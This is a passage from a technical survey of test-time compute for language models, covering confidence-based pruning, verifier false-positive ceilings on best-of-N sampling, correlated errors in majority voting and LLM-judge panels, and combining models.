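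Fu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Think with Confidence*, watched the model's confidence throughout the solution instead. Their measure is high when the model puts nearly all its probability on one next token and low when it spreads the probability over several. It is averaged over a sliding window of 2,048 tokens, because an average over the whole solution can hide a short stretch of confusion. The method, DeepConf, has four steps:

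1. Write 16 complete solutions and record the lowest window average in each.
2. Set a threshold that the most confident 10% of these solutions would pass, or 90% in a more lenient version.
3. Write more solutions, and stop any whose window average falls below the threshold.
4. Take a vote weighted by confidence, and finish when one answer has 95% of the weight or the number of solutions reaches 512.

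The table compares DeepConf with a plain vote among 512 complete solutions on three mathematics competitions. The percentages in brackets are the reductions in tokens.

| Model and competition | Plain vote | Lenient (90%) | Strict (10%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B, AIME 2025 | 97.1% | 97.0% (56%) | 97.9% (85%) |
| DeepSeek-8B, HMMT 2025 | 69.8% | 70.0% (24%) | 77.6% (64%) |
| GPT-OSS-120B, HMMT 2025 | 92.8% | 93.0% (32%) | 92.0% (76%) |
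| Qwen3-32B, BRUMO 2025 | 93.3% | 93.3% (37%) | 92.4% (56%) |

The lenient version matched the vote almost exactly, while the strict version produced both the large gains and the losses. Strict filtering fails when the model is confident and wrong. In a related test that ranked finished solutions by confidence over their last 2,048 tokens, keeping the top 10% lowered GPT-OSS-120B's accuracy on HMMT from 92.9% to 88.9%. The token savings overstate the effect of pruning, because some come from ending the vote early and the baseline, a fixed vote among 512 solutions, uses many tokens.

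The simplest signal uses only the text of the solutions. Park, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Funnel of Thoughts*, counted 21 words and phrases that express hesitation, such as "Wait" and "perhaps", in 115,200 solutions from six reasoning models. Correct solutions had 3.46 of them per thousand characters, and wrong ones had 6.14. At fixed points during generation, their method saves the answer of every solution that has finished and stops the unfinished ones with the most hesitation. It then picks the final answer by a vote among the saved answers and those of the remaining solutions.

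This method gave the same outcome, right or wrong, as a full vote among 32 solutions on 3,580 of 3,600 combinations of model and problem. On the other 20, it was right 12 times and the full vote eight times. It reduced total compute by 28.8% and waiting time by 37.6%. Saving the finished answers mattered because it left about 20 votes per problem, while pruning alone would have left about eight. Slim-SC, a competing method, stops solutions that are too similar to others, which can remove votes for the correct answer. It lost 4.7 points on the AIME problems.

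There is better evidence that pruning on hesitation is harmless than that hesitation identifies wrong solutions. Hard problems probably produce both more hesitation and more errors, so figures pooled over all problems exaggerate how well hesitation separates right from wrong solutions to the same problem. The same effect inflated the correlation of Landesberg's judge.

### Acting only on disagreement

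If every sample gives the same answer, no selector can change the result, so selection doesn't require a check. Agrawal and colleagues therefore run their checker only when the four samples disagree. On GSM8K, this rule skipped the check for 74.1% of problems and cut the extra tokens for checking from 168% of the sampling budget to 43.6%. On JEEBench, it skipped only 10.1%, and 46.2% of those unanimous answers were wrong. Checking them would not have helped select a better answer, but it could have identified problems where the system should draw more samples or decline to answer.

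Zhang, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Best-of-Evidence*, applied a similar principle to parts of an answer. Their method suits tasks where nobody can reliably check a whole answer but some of its claims are checkable. An answer about a medical image, for example, may state the type of scan, the body part and the main finding. The system lists the claims in all the candidates and records whether each candidate asserts, denies or doesn't mention each claim. Checking one claim can then count for some candidates and against others. A claim that all the leading candidates agree on isn't worth checking.

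Each candidate starts with a score based on how often its answer occurs. A check that supports a candidate multiplies its odds by κ ÷ (1 − κ), where κ measures how well that kind of check separates right candidates from wrong ones. A check that contradicts the candidate divides the odds by the same factor. With κ = 0.62, a candidate at 0.40 moves to 0.52 if supported and to 0.29 if contradicted. With κ = 0.5, the check has no effect. The system repeatedly picks the check with the largest expected improvement in the top score per unit of cost, until the budget runs out or no check is worth its cost.

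Shared checks can greatly reduce the amount of checking when candidates differ neatly, which real candidates rarely do. For example, if 64 candidates represent every combination of six yes-or-no claims, six checks identify the correct one, while checking whole candidates takes 60 attempts for a success rate above 95%.

The measured gains were small. On four sets of questions about medical images, with 16 candidates per question, Best-of-Evidence beat majority voting by 0.26 to 0.58 percentage points, and the difference was statistically clear on only two sets. The main weakness was the checks. For a model judging single claims, κ was between 0.50 and 0.54, barely better than chance. For judging whole answers it was between 0.61 and 0.72, even though smaller claims were supposed to be easier to check. Zhang and colleagues also estimated κ on the same questions they used for testing, so even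 these gains may be slightly optimistic.

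## The case that an imperfect selector sets a ceiling

Every verifier described so far sometimes accepts a wrong answer. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan argue in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) that this puts a hard limit on the accuracy that extra samples can achieve. Drawing more candidates makes it more likely that the verifier accepts one, but it doesn't lower the chance that an accepted candidate is wrong. Rejecting a correct candidate does less harm, because the system can keep drawing until the verifier accepts another correct one.

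### The success formula

Suppose that samples are independent and each is correct with probability p. With TPR and FPR for the verifier's true-positive and false-positive rates, let

- a = TPR × p, the chance that a sample is correct and the verifier accepts it
- s = a + FPR × (1 − p), the chance that the verifier accepts a sample at all.

The system submits one accepted candidate at random, and it fails if the verifier accepts none. The verifier accepts at least one of N samples with probability 1 − (1 − s)^N. An accepted candidate is correct with probability a/s, however many others the verifier accepts alongside it. Iyengar proves that the chance of submitting a correct answer is therefore

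S = (a/s) × (1 − (1 − s)^N).

As N grows, the second factor approaches 1 and accuracy approaches a/s, the precision ceiling. The table shows a problem where p = 0.3 and two verifiers that each accept 90% of correct candidates.

| Samples | Coverage | Accuracy, FPR 20% | Accuracy, FPR 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 27% | 27% |
| 4 | 76% | 58% | 68% |
| 8 | 94% | 65% | 84% |
| 16 | 99.7% | 66% | 88% |
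| No limit | 100% | 66% | 89% |

With one sample, the verifier lowers accuracy because it rejects a tenth of the correct answers and there is no other candidate to choose. Iyengar found the same kind of loss on SWE-Bench Verified, a set of real software issues. Using a language model to judge the code changes and filter single attempts reduced the share of issues resolved from 32.5% to 25.1%.

A system can also check candidates one at a time and submit the first that the verifier accepts, which gives the same accuracy with fewer samples. *When does a scaling result justify a different allocation?* (2026) gives the average number of draws as (1 − (1 − s)^N) ÷ s, where s is the probability that the verifier accepts a candidate and N is the cap on draws. With an FPR of 20% and a cap of 16, the average is 2.4 draws.

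The ceiling can also be written as

ceiling = 1 ÷ (1 + (FPR ÷ TPR) × (1 − p) ÷ p),

so it depends on the ratio of the verifier's two rates and on how hard the problem is. The verifier with an FPR of 20% has a ceiling of 98% on a problem that the model solves 90% of the time, and of 8% on one that it solves 2% of the time. If a correct answer turns up once in a thousand samples, the FPR has to be below about 0.09% before an accepted answer is more likely right than wrong. Very large values of N raise coverage mainly by finding such rare answers, and few verifiers are accurate enough to pick them out.

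### Flipping a perfect verifier's verdicts

Hou (2026), in *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs*, measured the effect by adding errors to a perfect verifier at known rates. The one-billion-parameter OLMo-2 model answered 512 GSM8K questions 32 times each. A program compared each answer with the answer key, then flipped its verdict with a set probability. A flip rate of 10% therefore gives a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 10%. The last column shows the result of the success formula at the model's average success rate of 20.9%.

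| Verdicts flipped | Measured accuracy | Formula with the average success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 77.2% | 99.9% |
| 10% | 53.1% | 70% |
| 30% | 28.7% | 38% |
| 50% | 21.1% | 21% |

The formula overestimates accuracy here because the ceiling is concave in p when TPR exceeds FPR, so its average over easy and hard questions is lower than its value at the average p. Average success rates overestimate coverage for the same reason. When half the verdicts are flipped, the ceiling on every question is p, so the two columns agree.

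Majority voting on the same samples scored 45.5%. A verifier that was wrong 10% of the time beat the vote, but one wrong 30% of the time did far worse. Hou also tried a check that looked only for the required answer format. It scored 21.3%, no better than a random choice, because most of the model's answers had that format, correct or not.

The same errors did much less damage in training. With 10% of verdicts flipped, selection kept 57% of the gain available from a perfect verifier, while two reinforcement-learning runs that used the flawed verdicts as rewards kept 91% and 106%. Training averages over many verdicts, while selection depends on a single accepted answer for each problem.

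The verification errors in Hou's study were random, so a wrong answer accepted once might be rejected the next time. A trained verifier may accept the same wrong answer every time, and Hou leaves open how far the result applies to such a verifier.

### Weaker models and fixed tests

Stroebl and colleagues studied errors that occur without tampering. They used the original HumanEval and MBPP tests as the verifier and treated a program as correct only if it also passed the tests added in HumanEval+ and MBPP+. Each model wrote at least 200 programs per HumanEval+ task and 50 per MBPP+ task.

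One task asked for a program that returns only the positive numbers in a list. CodeGen-6B, a small code model, wrote one that also converted every number to an integer. That program passed the original tests, which contained only integers, and failed the added tests, which included decimals.

Among programs that passed the original tests, the share that were wrong fell almost linearly as the model's single-sample accuracy rose, on both benchmarks. A weak model can't catch up with a strong one by sampling if its passing programs are correct less often than the strong model's single attempts. Several models were in that position relative to GPT-4o. The effect came mostly from tasks with poor tests. On 70 of the 150 HumanEval+ tasks and 128 of the 321 MBPP+ tasks, fewer than 90% of the passing programs were correct.

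Humans wrote the original tests used as the verifier. Stroebl and colleagues suspected that tests written by a language model would widen the gap, since such tests can also reject correct programs, but they didn't check this.

### Two meanings of "false positive"

Iyengar reanalysed the same programs and found what looks like the opposite. The original HumanEval tests accepted 1.5% of the wrong programs from Vicuna-7B, a weak open model, and 31% of those from GPT-4o. Across 17 models, the acceptance rate for wrong programs rose with single-sample accuracy, with a rank correlation of 0.97. Ten models on MBPP+ showed the same pattern.

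The two results use different denominators. Iyengar's rate is the share of wrong programs that pass the tests, which is the FPR in the success formula. Stroebl and colleagues report the share of passing programs that are wrong, which also depends on how many correct programs the model writes. The invented figures below show how one rate can rise while the other falls.

| Per 1,000 programs | Weak model | Strong model |
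|---|---|---|
| Correct, all accepted | 100 | 850 |
| Wrong | 900 | 150 |
| Wrong but accepted | 18 | 45 |
| Share of wrong programs accepted | 2% | 30% |
| Share of accepted programs that are wrong | 15% | 5% |

The strong model's mistakes are 15 times as likely to pass as the weak model's, but it makes so few of them that its accepted programs are more reliable. The ceiling depends only on the reliability of accepted programs, so the conclusion about weak models holds.

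Language models acting as judges also accept more of the wrong answers that stronger models write. *Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) had 15 models judge one another's answers. On mathematics problems, Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong answers from Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those from the stronger Qwen3-32B. Weak models often made visible errors, such as contradicting themselves. Strong models tended to make one early mistake and then reason consistently from it, so a judge had less to notice.

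For reward models, the effect may come mostly from calibration. Iyengar used 19 reward models to compare wrong answers from the 8-billion- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1. At a fixed threshold, the larger model's wrong answers passed more often with 16 of the 19. When Iyengar reset the threshold for each generator so that 90% of its correct answers passed, the larger model's wrong answers passed more often with only nine. A test suite has no such threshold to reset, but for both test suites and reward models, error rates measured with one generator are unsafe to reuse with another.

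### When a wrong answer has a cost

Under the success formula, accuracy never falls as N grows. But a benchmark scores a wrong answer the same as no answer. In practice, a buggy program that passes the tests can be worse than no program. Stroebl and colleagues therefore gave each correct submission a reward of 1, subtracted a penalty for each wrong one, and scored problems with no accepted program as 0. They ignored the cost of compute.

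Even so, the best number of samples was often below ten. When the penalty for a wrong program was four times the reward for a correct one, the best number was five or fewer for all four Llama 3.1 and Code Llama models in the main comparison. With a high enough penalty, the best choice was not to try.

If every problem were equally hard, the best number of attempts would be either zero or unlimited, because each new attempt would offer the same odds of a right or a wrong submission. A finite limit comes from mixing easy and hard problems. Stroebl and colleagues fitted a simple model to Llama-3.1-8B's results on HumanEval+. In that model, 58% of tasks are easy and 42% are hard. Each attempt has an 87% chance of solving an easy task and a 13% chance of solving a hard one. The tests accept every correct program and a quarter of the wrong ones. If the system stops at the first accepted program,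 these settings give the following chances.

| Attempt | Submits a correct program here | Submits a wrong program here | Largest penalty at which the attempt is worthwhile |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55.9% | 11.0% | 5.1 |
| 2 | 8.5% | 6.1% | 1.4 |
| 3 | 2.8% | 3.9% | 0.7 |
| 4 | 1.6% | 2.5% | 0.6 |

The first attempt solves most of the easy tasks. The remaining tasks are mostly hard ones, for which the generator writes more wrong programs than correct ones, so from the third attempt on, a submission is more likely to be wrong than right. If a wrong program does as much harm as a correct one does good, the system should stop after two attempts.

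*Mining or Synthesis?* (Rao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) found the same pattern in mathematics by having human experts recheck answers that an automatic verifier had accepted. The experts judged 28% of the accepted answers wrong on problems that needed two attempts, 35% on those that needed three or four, and 49% on those that needed five to eight. An answer that passes only after many failures therefore deserves more suspicion than one that passes at once.

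The risk rose steeply with more attempts for Llama-3.1-70B, but much more gradually for the Code Llama and Command families, where many more samples were worthwhile if errors did little harm. Stroebl and colleagues could not explain the difference.

### Right answers from wrong reasoning

In mathematics, even measuring coverage with an answer key can count flawed solutions as correct, because it checks only final answers. For *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) had people read solutions marked correct this way. Their false positive rate is the share of these solutions that skipped essential steps, misapplied a theorem, relied on an unjustified assumption or contained calculation errors that cancelled out.

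Accuracy generally rose with N under both answer-key and human grading, but a gap between the two remained at every N, so sampling more did not remove the flawed solutions. Flaws were more common on harder benchmarks, and model size alone did not explain them. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a small specialised model, had a lower rate of flawed solutions on AIME problems than the general-purpose Llama-3.1-70B, which skipped steps more often.

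Coverage fell the most when people did the grading instead of the answer key, and its lead over the accuracy of top-score selection shrank from large to much smaller. Some of the apparent selection loss may therefore come from candidates that the key marks correct but a careful verifier would rightly reject. In contrast, Brown and colleagues found that over 90% of correct GSM8K solutions had valid reasoning, but GSM8K is much easier. The study also left out models that write long chains of reasoning. Flawed reasoning also matters less when only the final number is needed than when a proof is.

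### How far the ceiling can move

The ceiling depends on the verifier, the generator and the selection rule, so improving any of them can raise it. *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization* (2026) reports that adding tests written by a language model to the original ones for 257 programming problems cut the average FPR from 8.27% to 2.11%. With p = 0.3 and no correct programs rejected, that would raise the ceiling from 84% to 95%. The new tests also rejected more correct programs on 134 of the problems, but rejecting a tenth of the correct programs would lower the ceiling only from 95.3% to 94.8%. Added tests help only if they exercise behaviour that differs between programs, which the generated tests of Galanti and colleagues often failed to do on BigCodeBench.

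A good verifier can also bring a weak generator much closer to a strong one. Zhou and colleagues found that, with GPT-4o as the judge, the gap between Gemma2-9B and Gemma2-27B shrank from 10.3 points to 2.5 on 181 fairly easy mathematics problems. Across whole sets of problems, most gaps between weak and strong models shrank by 30–50%. The smaller model gained more because its mistakes were easier to catch.

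The formula assumes a random choice among accepted candidates, so changing the selection rule can remove the ceiling on some problems. In the example with an FPR of 20%, 66% of accepted candidates are correct, so a majority vote among them would almost always choose the right answer given enough samples, even if all the wrong candidates share one answer. The vote fails on hard problems where the verifier accepts one particular wrong answer more often than the model produces the right one.

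With few samples, a verifier that rarely accepts wrong answers performs almost as well as one that never does. The two can differ only when the verifier accepts a wrong candidate, so Iyengar bounds the lost accuracy by N times the probability that a sample is both wrong and accepted. With p = 0.3, a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 1%, the bound for four samples is 2.8 points, and the actual loss is 0.8. Raising the FPR to 20% increases the actual loss to about 14 points, so a small N doesn't make up for a poor verifier.

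The best verifier for a few samples may not be the best for many. Saad-Falcon and colleagues point out that with many candidates, it is acceptable for a verifier to miss correct answers as long as its acceptances are reliable. For example, a stricter threshold might lower the true positive rate from 90% to 50% and the false positive rate from 20% to 5%.

| Samples (p = 0.3) | Lenient: TPR 90%, FPR 20% | Strict: TPR 50%, FPR 5% |
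|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27% | 15% |
| 4 | 58% | 45% |
| 8 | 65% | 65% |
| 16 | 66% | 78% |
| No limit | 66% | 81% |

On SWE-Bench Verified, Iyengar's planning method made the same tradeoff. It used no verifier for a single attempt, a lenient threshold for two, and a stricter one for four or more.

This also makes small trials a poor guide to large ones. In *ROC-N-Reroll*, Dorner et al. (2026) prove that accuracy depends on the verifier's whole ROC curve, which plots its TPR against its FPR at every threshold, and conclude that results with little compute generally can't predict results with a lot. Extrapolation works better when the forecast includes the verifier's errors. Iyengar used a simulated verifier and 32 trial samples per problem to forecast accuracy for up to 8,192 samples. A forecast based on the success formula was off by 1.9 points on average, while a power law fitted to the trial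 results was off by 7.6 because it kept predicting growth after accuracy had levelled off.

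## Do samples repeat the same mistakes?

Voting among samples or judges can correct a mistake only if enough of them don't share it. If most samples give the same wrong answer, or most judges accept it, adding more of them makes the wrong result look more certain. Samples from one model, verdicts from several judges and answers from different models can all share errors, but to different degrees.

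### How many independent votes a group is worth

If every pair of votes has the same error correlation ρ, then n votes are worth about

effective votes = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

independent ones. The correlation is 0 when votes go wrong independently and 1 when they always go wrong together. Aksu (2026), in *Odds Law*, gives the example of 1,000 voters with a correlation of 0.1, who are worth about 10 independent voters. However many more voters join, the group is never worth more than 1 ÷ ρ.

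The formula gives the variance of the share of correct votes. This variance shrinks towards zero as n grows if the votes are independent, but levels off at ρ times the variance of a single vote if they are correlated. A low number of effective votes therefore means that the vote share varies a lot, which may or may not produce wrong majorities.

Aksu also proves when correlated votes lead to a wrong majority. Suppose a question has two possible answers and the votes are independent once some shared circumstance is fixed, such as which problem the voters face. As n grows, the majority ends up wrong in exactly the circumstances where a single voter is right less than half the time. In all other circumstances the jury theorem applies, and the correlation only slows convergence. Two invented sets of problems illustrate the difference.

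| Problems | One vote | Error correlation | Effective votes, at most | Majority wrong in the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half have a 90% success rate, half 60% | 75% | 0.12 | 8 | 0% |
| Nine in ten have a 70% success rate, one in ten 30% | 66% | 0.06 | 16 | 10% |

The first set has the higher correlation but no permanent errors. A correlation alone therefore doesn't determine how accurate a large vote will be.

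In one common statistical model, each vote depends on a factor shared by all voters and a factor private to that voter. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) uses this model to derive the error rate that remains with unlimited voters. If each voter is 70% accurate and the combined factors have a correlation of 0.5 between voters, majority-vote accuracy levels off at about 77%. With perfect correlation, it stays at 70%.

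### Why one model repeats a wrong answer

For a given problem, separate samples from one model are independent, but they can still agree on a wrong answer because the model favours it. Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency*, tested how much of the agreement this explains. For each question, they used some batches of samples to estimate the model's preferences among wrong answers. They then simulated independent votes with those preferences and compared the result with a held-out batch.

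For three sizes of GPT-4.1, the simulation reproduced 81–93% of the agreement behind wrong majorities on GPQA-Diamond, a 198-question subset of GPQA, and 59–78% on AIME problems. For five open models that all used the same prompt and settings, it reproduced essentially all of it on both benchmarks. The GPT-4.1 samples came from 53 people who each wrote their own prompts, so the unexplained part may reflect preferences that changed with the prompt.

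If a model consistently prefers a wrong answer, drawing more samples won't change that preference. The model has to approach the problem differently, for example by reasoning for longer.

### What reasoning does to shared errors

Reasoning models and ordinary ones also differ in training, so comparing them shows little about the effect of reasoning. In *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, Althoubi (2026) instead ran two Qwen3 models, of 8 and 32 billion parameters, with reasoning on and off, keeping the weights, prompt and sampling settings the same. Four other open models provided a wider comparison. Each of the eight configurations answered 1,171 problems from five benchmarks eight times, which gave 74,944 samples.

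The main measure is the probability that two wrong answers to the same problem match. If n samples are wrong and nₐ of them give the particular answer a, it equals

Σ nₐ(nₐ − 1) ÷ (n(n − 1)),

where the sum runs over the different wrong answers. Six wrong samples that split four, one and one give (4 × 3) ÷ (6 × 5) = 0.4. The table shows the results for the 32-billion-parameter model. Its last two columns give the share of problems on which fewer than half the samples were correct, where a vote is most likely to fail. AMC is a mathematics competition for school students, and MMLU-Pro is a set of ten-option multiple-choice questions.

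| Benchmark | Wrong answers match, reasoning off | Reasoning on | Problems mostly wrong, reasoning off | Reasoning on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 30% | 49% | 11.8% | 3.0% |
| AIME | 10% | 19% | 78.7% | 13.9% |
| AMC | 16% | 59% | 31.4% | 4.8% |
| GPQA-Diamond | 61% | 74% | 38.8% | 27.3% |
| MMLU-Pro | 59% | 77% | 18.6% | 11.4% |

Across both model sizes, wrong answers matched more often with reasoning on in all ten comparisons. Most individual comparisons rest on few problems, and in four the margin of error included zero, so the evidence is mainly that the direction was consistent. Reasoning also left fewer and harder problems with errors to compare, so Althoubi repeated the analysis on problems where the model made at least two errors with reasoning and at least two without. The matching rate was again higher with reasoning in all nine comparisons that had enough problems.

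Reasoning narrowed the range of answers on problems with open-ended answers. The 8-billion-parameter model gave 522 different answers on MATH without reasoning and 339 with it. On multiple-choice questions, where the options were fixed, reasoning made the model's wrong choices cluster more heavily on one option.

This clustering should make voting worse, but reasoning also made the model wrong less often. Averaged over the ten comparisons, the share of problems on which fewer than half the samples were correct fell from 36.9% to 13.6%. The two effects roughly cancelled. On MATH, going from one sample to a vote among eight removed about a quarter of the errors, both for the four reasoning configurations and for the others. Accuracy rose by only 1.1 points for the reasoning configurations, compared with 3.5 for the others, because they had fewer errors to fix.

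Shared errors may still hurt voting on the remaining hard problems. When only a minority of the samples were correct, the vote found the right answer 9.8% of the time for reasoning models and 14.4% for the others. There were too few such problems to rule out chance as the reason for the difference (p = 0.10).

The same data suggest that one long attempt can be a better use of compute than a vote among short ones. With reasoning on, a single MATH solution from the 8-billion-parameter model took about 5,300 tokens and was right 94.8% of the time. With reasoning off, eight solutions took about 9,600 tokens in total, and the vote was right 89.4% of the time.

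### Weighting votes by confidence

When samples share a wrong answer, the model might still be less confident in it than in a correct one. Althoubi tested seven ways of weighting votes by confidence, using signals such as the probability of the answer, the length of the solution and the number of hedging words. One method combined six signals. Testing all seven on eight models and five benchmarks gave 280 comparisons with a plain vote.

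None of the tests showed a significant improvement after correcting for multiple testing. Even before correction, only five passed the 5% threshold, compared with 14 expected by chance. The weighted vote picked the same answer as the plain vote 98.5% of the time, and when they differed, the weighted vote was right 56.3% of the time. Wang and colleagues found much the same with PaLM in 2022.

Some signals changed direction. In the combined method for the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3, a high probability on the final answer counted for a solution when reasoning was off and against it when reasoning was on. The combination did no better than simple agreement on the four benchmarks that Althoubi had not used to fit it.

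The 280 comparisons cover only weighting. Methods that stop or discard low-confidence solutions, as DeepConf does, change which votes exist, so this result doesn't rule them out. Althoubi also used only eight samples per problem, so weights had little chance to change the winner.

### When voting lowers accuracy on most problems

On very hard questions, a model's most common answer is often wrong. In *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, Bahuguna (2026) drew at least 64 samples for each of the 198 GPQA-Diamond questions from two small models without long reasoning, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B. A 64-sample vote had lower expected accuracy than a single sample on 56.6% of questions for Qwen and 65.7% for Llama.

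Average accuracy still rose slightly, from 34.2% to 36.9% for Qwen and from 27.3% to 31.3% for Llama. The average could rise because the losses, though more common than the gains, were smaller. Suppose a model is right 20% of the time on each of two questions, where a wrong answer is more common, and 45% of the time on a third, where the right answer is the most common. Voting over many samples lowers accuracy to 0% on the first two and raises it to 100% on the third. Accuracy falls on two of the three questions, but the average rises from 28% to 33%.

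The share of questions on which voting does harm is therefore a poor guide to whether to vote on a whole benchmark. It does show how much a system could gain by voting only on the right questions. Choosing the best number of samples for each question in hindsight would have raised accuracy to 48.6% for Qwen and 44.0% for Llama. Those figures are somewhat inflated, because the same samples were used both to choose the number and to measure accuracy.

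Agreement among the samples did not identify which questions the models answered correctly. When at least 75% of Qwen's samples agreed, the most common answer was right 52.5% of the time. For Llama it was right 28.6% of the time, less often than when the samples were more divided. Bahuguna tested a rule that drew eight samples, submitted the leading answer if at least 75% agreed, and otherwise took a vote among 64. The rule used about a third fewer samples than always using 64, but its accuracy was within 0.14 points, so it avoided none of the harm.

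The model's confidence in its final answer was no better for this purpose. On Bahuguna's 69 held-out questions, Qwen samples that disagreed with the majority still typically favored their chosen letter over the next option by odds of hundreds of millions to one. The reasoning has apparently settled the answer by the time the model writes it, and just as firmly when the reasoning is wrong.

These results come from two weak models on one benchmark, and Llama's accuracy was barely above the 25% expected from guessing. Stronger models have the problem on fewer questions, but in Althoubi's data, the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 with reasoning on still gave mostly wrong answers to 27% of the questions in the same benchmark.

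### Panels of judges

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested whether judges built on different models make different mistakes. Nine judges from seven model families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, decided whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The paper compared their answers with the majority label from 100 human annotators per item.

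The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.39, so the nine judges were equivalent to 9 ÷ (1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2, independent votes. At that correlation, even an unlimited panel would be equivalent to only about 2.6. All nine judges were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, while independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item.

| Task | Panel of nine | Best single judge |
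|---|---|---|
| Sentence pairs, first set | 72.0% | 71.8% |
| Sentence pairs, second set | 77.7% | 84.2% |
| Choosing the likelier explanation | 88.7% | 91.2% |

Simulated judges with the same error rates but independent mistakes would have reached about 94% on the first set. Weighting judges by accuracy, or estimating their error patterns statistically, closed at most 11% of the gap between the real and simulated panels, even when the method had the correct labels. Systems such as Weaver may have the same problem, because their weights assume independent errors. Comparing panels with the best single judge is somewhat unfair to the panels, though, because finding that judge requires labelled data. Some items were also ambiguous and divided the human annotators, so some of the judges' shared "errors" may be defensible readings.

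A panel of judges can still be useful when many of their errors overlap. *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of automatic labelling for online shops, used 21 combinations of model and prompt as judges and estimated that they were worth about 2.6 independent votes. The panel still beat every individual judge. Errors correlated at 0.53 between judges from the same model family and 0.34 between judges from different families, so a new family added more than a new prompt.

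Lower correlation may not prevent many shared mistakes, however. If two checkers wrongly accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and their errors have correlation ρ, both accept the same false claim with probability

p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁)) × √(p₂(1 − p₂)).

Suppose two checkers each accept 20% of false claims. If the correlation between their errors is 0.36, they both accept the same false claim 9.8% of the time. Reducing the correlation to 0.26 lowers this to 8.2%. Reducing one checker's error rate from 20% to 15% while the correlation stays at 0.36 has about the same effect.

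In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) trained simple classifiers to read true-or-false verdicts from the internal activations of 15 open models. With one kind of classifier, pairs of models from different families had a correlation of 0.26, compared with 0.36 for pairs from the same family, and accepted the same false claim 8.9% of the time instead of 9.8%. With another kind, the correlation also fell, but shared mistakes rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. Picking a more accurate checker is likely to help more than picking one from a different company.

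### When more verdicts help

Several judges assessing the same candidate can also make the same mistake. Iyengar used Weaver's released data, in which eight LLMs judged answers from Llama 3.1 70B. A third of the 11,015 wrong answers to MATH problems were accepted by at least six of the eight judges.

Taking a majority vote over several verdicts makes a wrong answer less likely to be accepted if most judges would reject it, but more likely if most would accept it. If each verdict independently has a 30% chance of accepting a particular wrong answer, a majority of nine accepts it only 10% of the time. If the chance is 80%, the majority accepts it 98% of the time.

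Iyengar proves when the overall effect is harmful. Let Tₖ and Fₖ be the shares of correct and wrong candidates that a majority of k verdicts accepts. With many samples, k verdicts give a lower precision ceiling on a problem than a single verdict exactly when

Fₖ ÷ F₁ > Tₖ ÷ T₁.

The ceiling falls if the majority's acceptance of wrong answers grows by a larger factor than its acceptance of correct ones. Accepting more wrong answers doesn't lower the ceiling if acceptance of correct answers grows by the same factor or more.

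For the test, each verdict came from one of the eight judges, chosen at random. The table compares a majority of nine verdicts with a single verdict.

| Measure | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptance of wrong answers | × 1.05 | × 0.75 |
| Acceptance of correct answers | × 1.03 | × 1.07 |
| Average precision ceiling | about 72% either way | 57% to 64% |
| Change in accuracy, 4 to 64 samples | −0.3 to +0.1 points | +1.2 to +4.8 points |

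On MATH, the ceiling fell on 61% of problems, but the average barely changed. On GPQA, the ceiling rose on 86% of problems. Extra verdicts helped on GPQA because fewer wrong answers misled most of the judges.

The gain on GPQA does not account for the compute used by the extra verdicts. Iyengar also fixed the total compute, counting each verdict as one generated answer, and compared simple policies with the best choice in hindsight. Always using nine verdicts scored 3.8 points below that best choice on GPQA, and always using one scored 2.6 points below it. A policy based on a small labelled trial came very close to the best choice.

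The trial has to record which candidates each judge gets wrong, because judges make more mistakes on some problems than on others and averaging hides this. On GPQA with 64 samples, a forecast that used only the judges' average error rates predicted a 10-point gain from nine verdicts, about twice the actual 4.8. A forecast that used the verdicts on each problem's own candidates predicted 4.6 points.

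### What mixing models adds

Another way to try to get different errors is to sample from several models. According to Iyengar, when the total number of samples is fixed, replacing some of model A's samples with model B's raises coverage only if B does better than A on the problems that A still fails, so B's average accuracy matters less.

Different models often fail on the same problems. The success rates of Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Google's Gemma-7B on 128 MATH problems had a correlation of 0.80, and both models solved 38 of the problems less than 5% of the time. Mixing the two models would have added 5 points if their failures had been independent, but the measured gain was 1.6. Of 500 real software issues that 175 software agents had all attempted, 26 were not solved by any agent.

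Correlations between pairs of models don't determine how often all of them fail together. Suppose three models each miss two of four questions. If A misses 1 and 2, B misses 1 and 3, and C misses 1 and 4, every pair shares one missed question, and all three miss question 1. If C misses 2 and 3 instead, every pair still shares exactly one missed question, but each question gets a correct answer from at least one model. A perfect selector would score 75% in the first case and 100% in the second.

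Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, measured how often 67 models from 21 providers, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, fail on the same problems. On MATH, all of them failed on 5.2% of the problems, about 2.5 times what a standard statistical model based on pairwise correlations predicted, though the estimate rests on only 17 problems. Any system that submits one of the models' answers, whether it votes or sends each question to a single model, will also fail on the problems that every model misses.

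Most of the possible improvement below that cap was also hard to achieve. On a mixed set of easier benchmarks, the best single model of the 15 scored 92.3%, and picking the right model for each question would have given 96.7%. A trained router closed about 9% of that gap, with a margin of error that included zero. A language model used as the router chose the same model for every question.

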